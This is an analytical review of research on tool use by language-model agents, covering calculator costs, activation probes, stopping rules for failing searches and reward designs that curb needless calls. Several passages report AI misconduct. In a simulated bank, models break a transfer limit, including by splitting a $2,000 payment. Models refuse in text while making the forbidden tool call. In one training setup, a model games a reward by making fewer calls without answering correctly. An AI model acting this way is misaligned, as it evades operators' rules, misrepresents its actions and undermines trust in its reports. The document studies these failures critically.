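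Running the calculator helped, but not enough to offset the other effects of having it available. The model solved about 408 of the 2,500 versions only without the calculator, and about 55 only with it. Of the versions it solved with the working calculator but not with the placeholder, it could solve 95.4% with no tool, so most of the calculator's apparent benefit was on versions the model could already solve.

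The two large changes result partly from the design. The prompt told the models to use the calculator for *all* arithmetic and not to compute anything without it, and the set-up made the first call compulsory. A model that follows those rules and gets a placeholder back has no permitted way to finish the calculation. A broken calculator may therefore explain much of the 37.9-point loss, and repairing it may explain much of the 27.8-point gain.

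The overall loss of 14.1 points doesn't have this problem, but the calling process may not be its only cause. The prompt without a tool included instructions to write out the calculation step by step before answering, while the prompt with a tool included instructions to give a final answer followed by a brief explanation, so the model may have written out less of its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini made only 1.45 calls per problem on average, and its most common failure was making too few successful calls to complete the calculation.

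GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% even when the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model entered, compared with 90.7% with no tool, so better arithmetic wouldn't have closed the gap for this model. The distracting sentences don't explain the gap either, although Zhang and colleagues present the tax as a problem of noisy input. On the original problems, which don't have those sentences, the calculator lowered the model's score by 17.8 points, more than it did on average.

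Accuracy fell much less on HotpotQA, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several passages, and the models had search and reading tools available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one bad step can ruin a long calculation, while a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or from memory.

None of the four conditions offers a tool that the model is free to ignore, so the experiment can't measure the effect of presence alone. *AlphaDiana* (2026) comes closer by removing only the tool descriptions and related instructions from a harness. It tested Qwen and Kimi models on science questions and competition mathematics. Removing the tools lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and task in the harness ZeroClaw, but raised it in three of the four in OpenCode. With OpenCode on 30 mathematics problems, Kimi was right in 116 of 120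 attempts without tools and 104 with them. However, it solved all 30 problems at least once with tools and only 29 without them.

In *ReVision* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answered 11,572 questions about images with and without tools. Tools raised its accuracy on all six benchmarks but turned some correct answers into wrong ones. With tools, a model can also reach a correct answer through weaker reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) describes models with a code interpreter that search for an answer numerically and skip the proof the problem requires.

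The cost of tools also varies between agents. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) tested this on software repairs by limiting agents to a single tool that runs code. The restriction cut the cost of OpenAI's Codex agent by 19.9%. Claude's cost was 14.4% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Payment rules with and without a transfer tool

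A more serious possibility is that a model will follow a rule when it can only reply in text but break it when it can act, for example by transferring money. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested this with a simulated bank in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. The bank's rules prohibited any single transfer above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit.

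Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each handled five kinds of request, 50 of each kind, in three conditions. In the first, the models could only write text. In the other two, they had a transfer tool, which carried out forbidden transfers in one condition and blocked them in the other. The table combines the two tool conditions and counts blocked attempts as violations.

| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tool | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tool |
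|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, a user asks for a $2,000 transfer and calls it an internal correction. The model refuses and cites the limit when it can only reply in text, but sends two payments of $1,000 when it has the tool.

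The comparison doesn't establish the causal effect that the paper's title claims. A model without a transfer tool can't make forbidden transfers, so adding the tool could only raise the rate from zero. The text-only figures instead measure how often the model's reply broke the policy or advised breaking it. A model that can't move money can also decline for that reason alone, regardless of the policy. It would be fairer to have the text-only model write out the exact transfer it would order, and to judge both versions by the same standard.

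The abstract also says both models complied perfectly in text, which conflicts with Mistral's 18% violation rate on two kinds of request. In emergencies, Mistral's violation rate was the same with and without the tool.

Yu and colleagues also report that on requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases but completed them in only 41%. They conclude that safeguards can hide how often a model tries to break a rule. But 41 is half of 82, and forbidden transfers were blocked in half of the runs with a tool. Llama probably attempted violations equally often with and without the block and completed all of them when nothing stopped it, in which case the gap would show only that the block worked.

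The $2,000 example has a problem too. The model's first call should have been the same in both conditions, because it had received the same prompt, hadn't yet seen a result from the tool, and was running on settings meant to remove randomness. But when the tool blocks forbidden transfers, the model begins with a single payment of $2,000 instead of two smaller ones.

The experiment still shows that these two older models often broke a clearly stated rule when they had the means to. Llama did so on 63% of plain requests, although a template that asks for a function call could also have contributed. There is better evidence for the wider lesson that a model may refuse in text and still act. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused a request in text while making the forbidden tool call.

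*The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents a broader set of tools without changing their instructions about what to do. It found a link between the tools available and whether agents acted on their interpretation of the task. Because the broader set also made files easier to edit, the paper describes this link as an association rather than a causal effect.

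## Whether models know that a call is not needed

When an agent looks up an answer it could have given without the tool, the model may have misjudged its own ability. Or it may contain a usable signal that the call is unnecessary but make the call anyway.

Zeng and colleagues favour the explanation that models misjudge whether they need a tool. They grouped math problems by each model's accuracy over 1,024 unaided runs and counted its Python calls in eight further runs with the tool. The number of calls did not consistently fall as unaided accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time unaided. That is about four times its rate on easy problems in their main test, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up. On problems they almost never solved unaided, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no calls.

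Zeng and colleagues call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion". They think models underestimate themselves on problems they can solve, and wrongly believe they have already solved some problems they can't. Such an illusion would produce tool calls unrelated to ability, but so would a habit of calling tools, even in a model that judged its ability perfectly. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers need to measure the model's judgement independently of its calls.

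### Reading need from a model's activations

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which feed into the next layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{tool needed}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + b$$

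Suppose a model had only two activations, and the trained probe had weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant *b* of −1. If a multiplication of two huge numbers produces activations of 2 and 0.5, then *z* is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability that the model needs a tool is 82%. If 12 + 7 produces activations of 0.2 and 0.9, *z* is −1.6 and the probability is 17%. Real probes work the same way with far more activations. Sun and colleagues used 59,392 for their smallest model and 663,552 for their largest, all from the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything.

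They trained and tested these probes on their own benchmark, When2Tool, which has 18 simulated environments. These test calculation, factual knowledge, or the ability to follow a procedure, such as tracing a program. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. In the history environment, an easy task asks when humans first landed on the Moon, and a hard one asks for the date of a fictional treaty. The models were four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7B to 32B), Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

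With a neutral prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, almost two per task. Only 50 of those tasks were in an environment where looking something up takes two calls, so hundreds of the calls were unnecessary even if the model needed a tool for every task. But the "easy" label is only a rough guide to whether a model needs a tool. Without tools, Llama-3.3-70B solved about 75% of the easy tasks and Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37%, so the smaller model may have needed many of the 864 calls it made on the same tasks.

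For each model, the researchers labelled 900 training tasks by whether the model solved them without tools, then tested the probe on 2,250 new tasks. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't. The six probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96, while guessing would score 0.5.

The probe could achieve a high AUROC just by recognizing the type of task, because the environments differ so much. For example, it could learn that models usually fail to compute hashes. It could also detect general difficulty instead of this particular model's limits. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B, using only the benchmark's easy and hard labels. When the two probes steered the model to similar numbers of calls, its accuracy was 82.2% with the difficulty probe and 84.8% with the original. Training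 on the model's own results therefore helped slightly, though part of the gain may be due to the difficulty probe having fewer training examples. When the researchers applied the When2Tool probe to six ordinary question-answering datasets without retraining it, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

### Using the signal to decide

Prompts that discourage tool calls also remove needed ones. On average across the six models, a prompt that described tools as expensive cut 0.46 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. On hard tasks, it cut only 0.35 calls per task, but accuracy fell by 11.1 points. Telling models to use tools only if necessary had little effect, cutting 0.06 calls per task.

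Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it was going to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call, probably because it had trouble with the format.

Sun and colleagues' alternative, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe predicts that the model can answer without a tool, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from that sentence but can still do the opposite of what it says. On average, the method cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. It cut about as many calls as the prompt about expense, with a fifth of the loss in accuracy.

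That average includes a loss of 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and a gain of 5.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B. The gain is weak evidence about the probe, because Llama-3.3-70B behaved almost identically whatever threshold the researchers set for choosing between the two sentences. Its accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2%, so starting the reply with any sentence about tools probably helped it. The Qwen models are a better test of the probe, and their calls fell by 21% to 52%, with accuracy changes ranging from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.0 points.

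The method also did well on real search questions. Its largest saving there was on the 2WikiMultihopQA dataset, where it cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 670 to 297 and raised accuracy from 36.4% to 39.2%. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches almost as much, to 312, with accuracy of 36.0%. Most of the saving therefore didn't require any information about which questions needed a search.

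### Overuse and underuse in the same models

Some models skip needed calls more often than they make unneeded ones. Cheng and colleagues compared when four small open-weight models needed a tool with when they called it. They counted a tool as needed unless the model answered correctly in all ten runs without it. The models either made an unneeded call or skipped a needed one on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions in TruthfulQA. These rates combine overuse with underuse, but the published counts are enough to calculate how often each model called the tool when it was needed and when it wasn't.

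| Model | Arithmetic, calculator not needed | Arithmetic, calculator needed | TruthfulQA, search not needed | TruthfulQA, search needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 76% | 18% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 26% | 21% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 25% | 17% | 26% |

Qwen3-8B on arithmetic and Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA are the two cases that fit the usual picture of an agent that calls tools too readily. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B searched needlessly on 189 questions and skipped a needed search on 153. On arithmetic, the three models other than Qwen3-8B skipped the calculator on 70% to 75% of the problems where they needed it. Llama-3.2-3B was less likely to use the calculator when it needed it than when it didn't. It skipped 1,559 needed calls and made 600 unneeded ones.

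The strict definition of need exaggerates this underuse, because a model that is right in nine runs out of ten loses little by skipping the calculator. The mismatch rate is also a poor measure of judgement, because in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the model would have had a lower rate by never calling the tool.

These figures don't fit well with the idea that models generally underestimate their own knowledge. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but skipped two-thirds of the searches it needed, so if misjudgement explains both, the model must underestimate its ability to calculate and overestimate what it knows without searching. Its calculator use also rose with need, from 45% to 76%, which would be unlikely if it could not tell at all when it needed help.

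### Where the mismatch arises

To find where these errors arise, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. For each question, they compared the actual need, the need probe's reading from the last layer just before the model replied, and what the model did. In most mismatches, the probe's reading was right and the model acted against it. This happened even when the reading was close to 0 or 1, so uncertainty doesn't explain it. They conclude that most of the mismatch arises between recognizing the need and acting on it, and call this a "knowing-doing gap".

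The problem with this conclusion is that the need probe was trained to predict whether a call was actually needed. The more accurate the probe is, the more of the model's errors will appear to arise after recognition. A perfect probe would place every error between recognition and action, even if the model made no use of the signal. The result therefore shows that the activations contain information about need, but not that the model formed a judgement and then ignored it.

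Cheng and colleagues also found that the weights of the two probes are almost perpendicular at the position where the model chooses its next token. In Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model that they checked separately, the cosine similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. This fits the idea that the need signal has little influence on whether the model makes the call. But the same result would be expected if the two directions were unrelated, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of activations are nearly always close to perpendicular.

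A more useful test is whether the signal can improve decisions on new questions. Cheng and colleagues forced a call when the need probe predicted one was necessary and blocked calls otherwise. On arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B's mismatch rate fell from 37.8% to 14.8%. Never calling would have left it at about 41%, so the probe must have helped identify which problems needed the calculator. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, but never calling would have lowered it to about 14%, so most of the improvement could have come from making fewer calls.

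The question itself may reveal some information about whether a call is needed. A long chain of sums is harder than 21 + 59, and a probe could learn this from the length of the expression. Cheng and colleagues give a similar explanation for why need was easier to detect on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives few clues to difficulty.

### Does a readable signal count as knowing?

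A successful probe shows only that someone with access to a model's activations can find out whether the model needs a tool. Researchers decide what the probe looks for and supply the labelled examples, so its success isn't enough to establish Sun and colleagues' claim that models "already know" when they need tools. Similarly, a laboratory test can find clear evidence of diabetes in a blood sample without the patient knowing about the disease.

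The case that a model knows a call is not needed would be stronger if its internal signal of need affected what it did or said. There is good evidence of such an effect for the signal of the decision to call. When Cheng and colleagues shifted the activations along the call probe's direction, they reversed at least 94.5% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic in the two models they tried. They did not do the same for need because, they argued, no output faithfully shows what a model believes. The evidence that need plays any part in the decision is therefore still correlational.

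Before each question, each model had to answer yes or no when asked whether it needed a tool. On arithmetic, the agreement between these answers and actual need was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it didn't need a tool for any question in TruthfulQA. Qwen3-8B's answers on arithmetic were no more accurate than its ordinary calls, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.22 for the calls.

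The models mostly acted in line with the answers they gave. On arithmetic, their actions contradicted their answers in only 2% to 20% of cases, and Qwen3-8B changed its decision on 49% of the problems compared with the ordinary prompt. In this test, the models misjudged whether they needed the tool and then acted on that judgement. This is closer to Zeng and colleagues' explanation than to models failing to act on what they know.

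A finer measure of self-assessment did better. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability of the answer "No" in place of the probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1% with this method and 90.4% with the probe. So the activations contain more information about whether a tool is needed than the model's answers do, but the difference here was only about three percentage points.

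Both explanations are therefore partly right. Models' statements about whether they need a tool are often wrong, while their activations contain a better signal that has too little effect on their calls. Developers who have the model's weights can use that signal, whether or not it counts as knowledge. With a closed model, they usually can't read the activations and have to rely on the model's statements.

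### Searching on after useless results

An agent also has to decide when to stop. The evidence that models judge correctly but don't act on it is better here, because the models state their judgement in words. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang and colleagues gave agents factual questions, a small collection of paragraphs to search, and a limit of eight actions, including the final answer. In some runs, every search returned a paragraph that belonged to a different question. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so it couldn't affect the agent's next action.

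The models whose judgements were recorded judged a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. On the remaining questions, these five agents nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions, without giving an answer.

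When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, but it answered only one of them when it wasn't forced to.

An agent that judged five results useless could still reasonably expect a sixth search to work, since a reworded query might succeed or the source might recover. The prompt also didn't mention the limit, or that an unanswered question would count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overrated continuing, which could explain its behaviour. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443 such points.

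### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent might stop more often after five useless results than after two only because it has taken more actions. If a source fails from the start, the fifth useless result comes later in the run than the second, so an agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever it had found, would appear to be responding to the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing different histories at the same step. Suppose two agents have each seen five results. One judged all five useless, while the other judged the second useful and the rest useless. Both have used the same number of actions and both have just seen a useless result, so they differ only in how long the source has been failing and whether it ever helped. The measure is

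$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{an earlier result useful})$$

Δ is positive if the agent stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero if it stops based only on how long it has been running. A negative Δ means the agent is more likely to answer after finding something useful, which can be sensible.

The four open models that Zhang and colleagues tested most fully, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, had values between −0.11 and −0.02 when left alone. Useful evidence could have caused these values, so the researchers separately estimated the effect of each further useless result. In the three smaller models, each such result lowered the probability of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

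### What instructions changed

Telling agents more mostly changed when they stopped calling the tool rather than why. Permission to answer from memory had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often too early. When the source was set to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

When the prompt included the limit of eight actions, a counter and a warning that unanswered questions would count as wrong, the three smaller models usually waited until the last action to answer. When the limit was doubled to sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth action and made about twice as many calls to the failing source without getting more answers right. This does no harm if calls are free. On average across working, failing and recovering sources, these models got about as many answers right with the limit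 stated as with any other single instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B got far more right than it did with no added instruction.

The most direct instruction was to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it only partly (Δ = 0.09 and 0.08), while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early whether or not they had judged the results useless. The smaller models didn't do any better when the harness showed them a running count of the results they had judged useless, so losing count doesn't explain why they failed to follow the instruction.

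Some models switched from a failing search tool to another more readily than they stopped searching. The researchers added a backup search, and the prompt recommended using it when the main search returned nothing useful. When the main search failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. The two Qwen3 models could evidently act on a useless result when they had another search to try.

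### Letting the harness decide

The rule worked when the harness enforced it. After five consecutive results that the model judged useless, the harness removed the search tools, so the model could only answer. The four open models' Δ rose to between 0.33 and 0.37, which follows from the design because the harness now made the decision. Two other results are more informative. The average success of these models and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points, and doubling the limit didn't delay the stopping point.

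Part of this gain came simply from forcing an answer, regardless of when. In a control, the harness replaced the smaller models' judgements with random ones that were "useless" equally often. The random judgements produced about three-quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, just over half for Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B. The rest came from when the answer was forced, but a crude program that called a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well as the models' own judgements.

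Asking for a judgement after every result adds three to five model calls per question, which could outweigh the savings from fewer searches. All the open models except Qwen2.5-7B usually state their judgements in their reasoning. For models that do this, Zhang and colleagues found that a keyword program can pick out the judgement with fewer model calls, and success stayed within one point of success with the original rule.

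The rule also has to suit the source. When the source recovered after exactly five failures, the harness stopped searching just before the search would have worked, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41.0% to 19.7%. The scoring also favours forced answers, because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 questions right but didn't get 170 others right, and a user might have preferred to hear that the search had failed.

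Larger models and models that reason at length did not reliably use the evidence to decide when to stop calling a tool. When the source kept failing, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. But when the source would have recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception. Without any instruction, it answered 69 of 100 questions when the source was failing. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had failed from the third result onwards. Even so, it sometimes kept going until it ran out of actions. In a separate run, the enforced rule took effect on 65 questions. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 used up all its actions without answering on 29 of those. The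 corresponding figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 282 of 284. The rule raised Claude Sonnet 5's success with a failing source from 40% to 51%.

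## How training produces overuse and can reduce it

Training affects how readily a model calls tools, while probes and harness rules correct its calls after training. Overuse could come from rewards that depend only on the final answer, or from training examples in which nearly every task includes a tool call. The evidence for the first explanation is much stronger.

### Why rewarding right answers encourages calls

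Developers often train tool use with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome-only reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how many tool calls the model made.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

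$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The result, *A*, is the attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of everything the model generated in that attempt, including its tool calls, if *A* is positive, and lowers it if *A* is negative.

Suppose a model attempts a math problem four times with Python available. Three attempts are correct, using zero, one and four calls, and the fourth is wrong and uses no calls. The table gives each attempt's advantage under an outcome-only reward and under two rewards that subtract a penalty for each call.

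| Attempt | Outcome-only | 0.05 off per call | 0.3 off per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | +0.58 | +0.77 | +1.27 |
| Right, one call | +0.58 | +0.65 | +0.66 |
| Right, four calls | +0.58 | +0.28 | −1.17 |
| Wrong, no calls | −1.73 | −1.70 | −0.76 |

Under the outcome-only reward, the correct attempt with no calls and the correct attempt with four calls get the same advantage. The two attempts with calls have an average advantage of +0.58, and the two without calls average −0.58 because one of them failed. Training on this group therefore makes calls more likely, including the extra ones in the four-call attempt.

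An outcome-only reward doesn't penalize calls, so it sets *c* to zero in the earlier rule that a call is worth making if (*q* − *p*)*V* > *c*. Zeng and colleagues point out that the best policy is then to make a call even if it raises the chance of a right answer by only 0.01 percentage points.

If all four attempts at a problem are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training that rewards only the final answer therefore can't correct needless calls on problems the model always gets right, where they are most clearly needless. The version of GRPO that Zeng and colleagues used leaves such problems out. The model can still learn a habit of calling Python on harder problems and carry it over to the ones it always gets right.

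The argument depends on calls sometimes helping. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model learned to use visual tools on images, and its calls fell from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12 during reinforcement learning. *OpenThinkIMG* attributes the drop to training that implicitly penalized superfluous calls.

### What a penalty can get wrong

Subtracting 0.05 per call breaks the tie between the three right answers. All of them still have positive advantages, but the direct answer now has the highest and the four-call answer the lowest. Attempts with calls still do better on average than attempts without, which is reasonable for a problem that the model sometimes fails without the tool.

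With a penalty of 0.3 per tool call, a right answer that uses four calls earns a reward of −0.2, less than the 0 for a wrong answer. The model would then learn to guess on problems that need four calls.

Penalizing tool calls in wrong answers does harm even if the penalty is tiny. Suppose all four attempts at a problem fail, with zero, one, two and four calls. An outcome-only reward gives them all the same score. With a penalty, the attempt with no calls gets an advantage of +1.18 and the one with four calls gets −1.52. These figures are the same whether the penalty is 0.05 or 0.0001 per call, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the penalty's size. The model learns to stop trying tools on the problems it can't solve, where it may need them most.

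The same cancellation occurs if all four attempts are right, so a right answer with four calls would also get −1.52. Fang and Sun (2026) call this "sign reversal" in *AdaTIR*. They argue that it makes training unstable because it discourages the valid reasoning in an attempt along with the extra calls.

### Calls during outcome-only training

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on examples of tool use, then trained them by reinforcement learning on math problems, with a reward that depended only on the outcome. During the reinforcement learning, the 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool calls per problem on AIME competition problems.

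Zeng and colleagues describe the increase during training as 65%, but the 7B model's calls tripled. The 65% matches the difference between two groups of models in their paper. On easy GSM8K problems, four models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 calls, while six ordinary open-weight models averaged 0.86. The groups differ in more than their training, so the increase within a single model is better evidence of training's effect.

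Some of the extra calls were probably useful, since the 7B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 10.4% to 40.0% with training. To estimate how many calls a problem could justify, Zeng and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model 1,024 times and took the largest number of calls it needed for a right answer. Reinforcement learning pushed the models past this limit, but a model that has learned to solve harder problems may also need more calls than before.

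GSM8K is a better test of needless calls because its problems are easier. On GSM8K, outcome-only training raised the 7B model's calls per problem from 1.5 to 2.2 but lowered the 32B model's from 1.0 to 0.5. The training therefore made the larger model call Python less on easy problems and more on hard ones, which is roughly what a developer would want. This result may not be typical, because ReTool-32B, which Zeng and colleagues list separately, was also trained with outcome-only rewards and made 2.5 calls per GSM8K problem.

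### Changing the reward

Changing the reward provides stronger evidence that it matters. Zeng and colleagues further trained models that had already gone through outcome-only training, using a "balanced" reward that subtracted 0.05 for each tool call when the answer was right. The table shows accuracy and average calls per problem.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
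| 7B, outcome-only | 92.3%, 2.2 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls |
| 7B, balanced | 92.4%, 0.3 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |
| 32B, outcome-only | 94.1%, 0.5 calls | 56.9%, 3.2 calls | 54.7%, 4.1 calls |
| 32B, balanced | 94.9%, 0.1 calls | 59.2%, 1.5 calls | 53.3%, 1.7 calls |

Zeng and colleagues report that calls fell by an average of 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model across the three tests. These figures count all calls, although the abstract describes them as cuts in *unnecessary* calls. The GSM8K results come closest to supporting that description. The 7B model's calls there fell by more than 85% with no loss of accuracy, so it hadn't needed most of them.

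Accuracy stayed about the same overall. The largest drop, 4.2 percentage points for the 7B model on AIME 2024, equals just over one of the 30 problems. The balanced runs also used 32 attempts per problem instead of 16, but in separate runs the number of attempts had little effect on the number of tool calls.

Zeng and colleagues also tried preference training, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They ran models many times on GSM8K training problems and paired responses that had few tool calls, which were preferred, with responses to the same problem that had many. This cut ReTool-32B's calls by 82.8% but Qwen3-8B's by only 22.7%.

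They present this as making a model's estimate of its own knowledge more accurate. The pairs could equally have taught a general preference for fewer calls. ReTool-32B's results fit a mixture of the two, because its calls fell by 80% on GSM8K, 61% on AIME 2024 and 19% on AIME 2025, while its accuracy rose on all three. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose on GSM8K and AIME 2025 but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024.

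### Rewarding the fewest calls that work

A fixed penalty is the same whether a question needs three searches or none. In *OTC*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead compare the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest the same model has needed to answer that question correctly. They multiply the reward for correctness by a factor that is highest when the two numbers match.

The GRPO version of Wang and colleagues' reward depends on the fewest searches the model has needed to answer a question correctly. Suppose the limit is four searches. If the model has answered correctly without searching, a right answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one and 0.5 with four. If the fewest searches that have worked is two, a right answer earns 1 with two searches and 0.87 with four. A wrong answer always earns nothing. When Wang and colleagues added the call term to the reward instead of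 multiplying by it, the model learned to earn more by making fewer calls, without getting the answer right. Penalizing calls in wrong answers causes the same failure.

Search-R1 trains models to search using a reward based only on the outcome. On HotpotQA, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with Search-R1 averaged 3.74 searches per question and answered 38.0% correctly. The same model trained with the new reward and GRPO averaged 1.01 searches and answered 36.6% correctly.

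That comparison changes the training algorithm as well as the reward, because Search-R1 used PPO. With PPO in both cases, searches fell to 1.46 and accuracy was 38.3%, so the reward could cut searches by 61% without reducing accuracy. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary, which may have contributed to the drop.

The method also removed some searches that the models needed. On Bamboogle, a set of questions outside the training data, the GRPO version cut the 7B model's searches from 3.64 to 0.78, and accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The PPO version averaged 1.83 searches and scored 39.1%. In preliminary tests with a 1.5B math model that could run code, calls on AIME 2024 fell from 2.0 to 0.6 and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%.

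Fang and Sun reduce this risk by penalizing tool calls only when the model answers an easy question correctly. They count a question as easy if the model gets it right in more than a fifth of its attempts, so the penalty still applies to many fairly hard questions. They also cap the penalty's influence so it can't outweigh correctness.

Their comparison better isolates the new method's effect, since both versions start from the same model and otherwise use the same settings. For Qwen2.5-7B, tool calls on GSM8K fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, calls fell less, from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%.

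Fang and Sun also tested their models on AIME 2024 with tool calls blocked. A model trained with the penalty scored 4.8 percentage points higher than the one trained without it. The penalty may have improved the model's unaided reasoning as well as its choice of when to call tools. If so, training with the penalty made some previously necessary calls redundant.

### Metis and the 98% figure

Metis, a model from Alibaba, answers questions about images and can run Python, search the web and search by image. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its rate of redundant tool calls is near zero, giving 2% as an example, compared with 98% under outcome-only training.

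The model was trained from Qwen3-VL-8B using two separate advantages. The first compares all attempts on correctness. The second compares only the correct attempts, giving each a reward of 1/(*T* + 1), where *T* is its number of tool calls. Training combines the two, with a weight of 0.15 on the second.

In the earlier example, the right answers with zero, one and four calls would earn efficiency rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their combined advantages would be about +0.77, +0.55 and +0.41, and the wrong answer would stay at −1.73. These values are close to those produced by the simple 0.05 penalty. The two methods differ more when every attempt is right, because the simple penalty then produces full-sized advantages, while Metis's weight keeps them at 15% of that size.

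Zeng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cut tool calls by more than half using a single reward for correctness and efficiency. Yan and colleagues argue that such a reward can't curb overuse, because a small penalty is lost among the differences in correctness and a large one suppresses needed calls. A large penalty can do that, but given these results, the claim about small penalties is too strong.

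The 98% and 2% appear to be overall rates of tool use, not rates of redundant use. In their abstract, Yan and colleagues write only that Metis reduces "tool invocations" from 98% to 2%. They don't describe a test of whether each call was redundant, or say which benchmark the figures come from. Whether 2% is a good rate depends on how many of the questions need tools.

The benchmark also matters for explaining Metis's accuracy. Metis scored 65.2% on the math benchmark WeMath, compared with 38.8% for the model it started from, and Yan and colleagues credit its use of Python for much of this gain. If Metis used tools on only 2% of those questions, tool calls could directly account for at most 2 of the 26 points, and the rest would have to come from better reasoning without tools.

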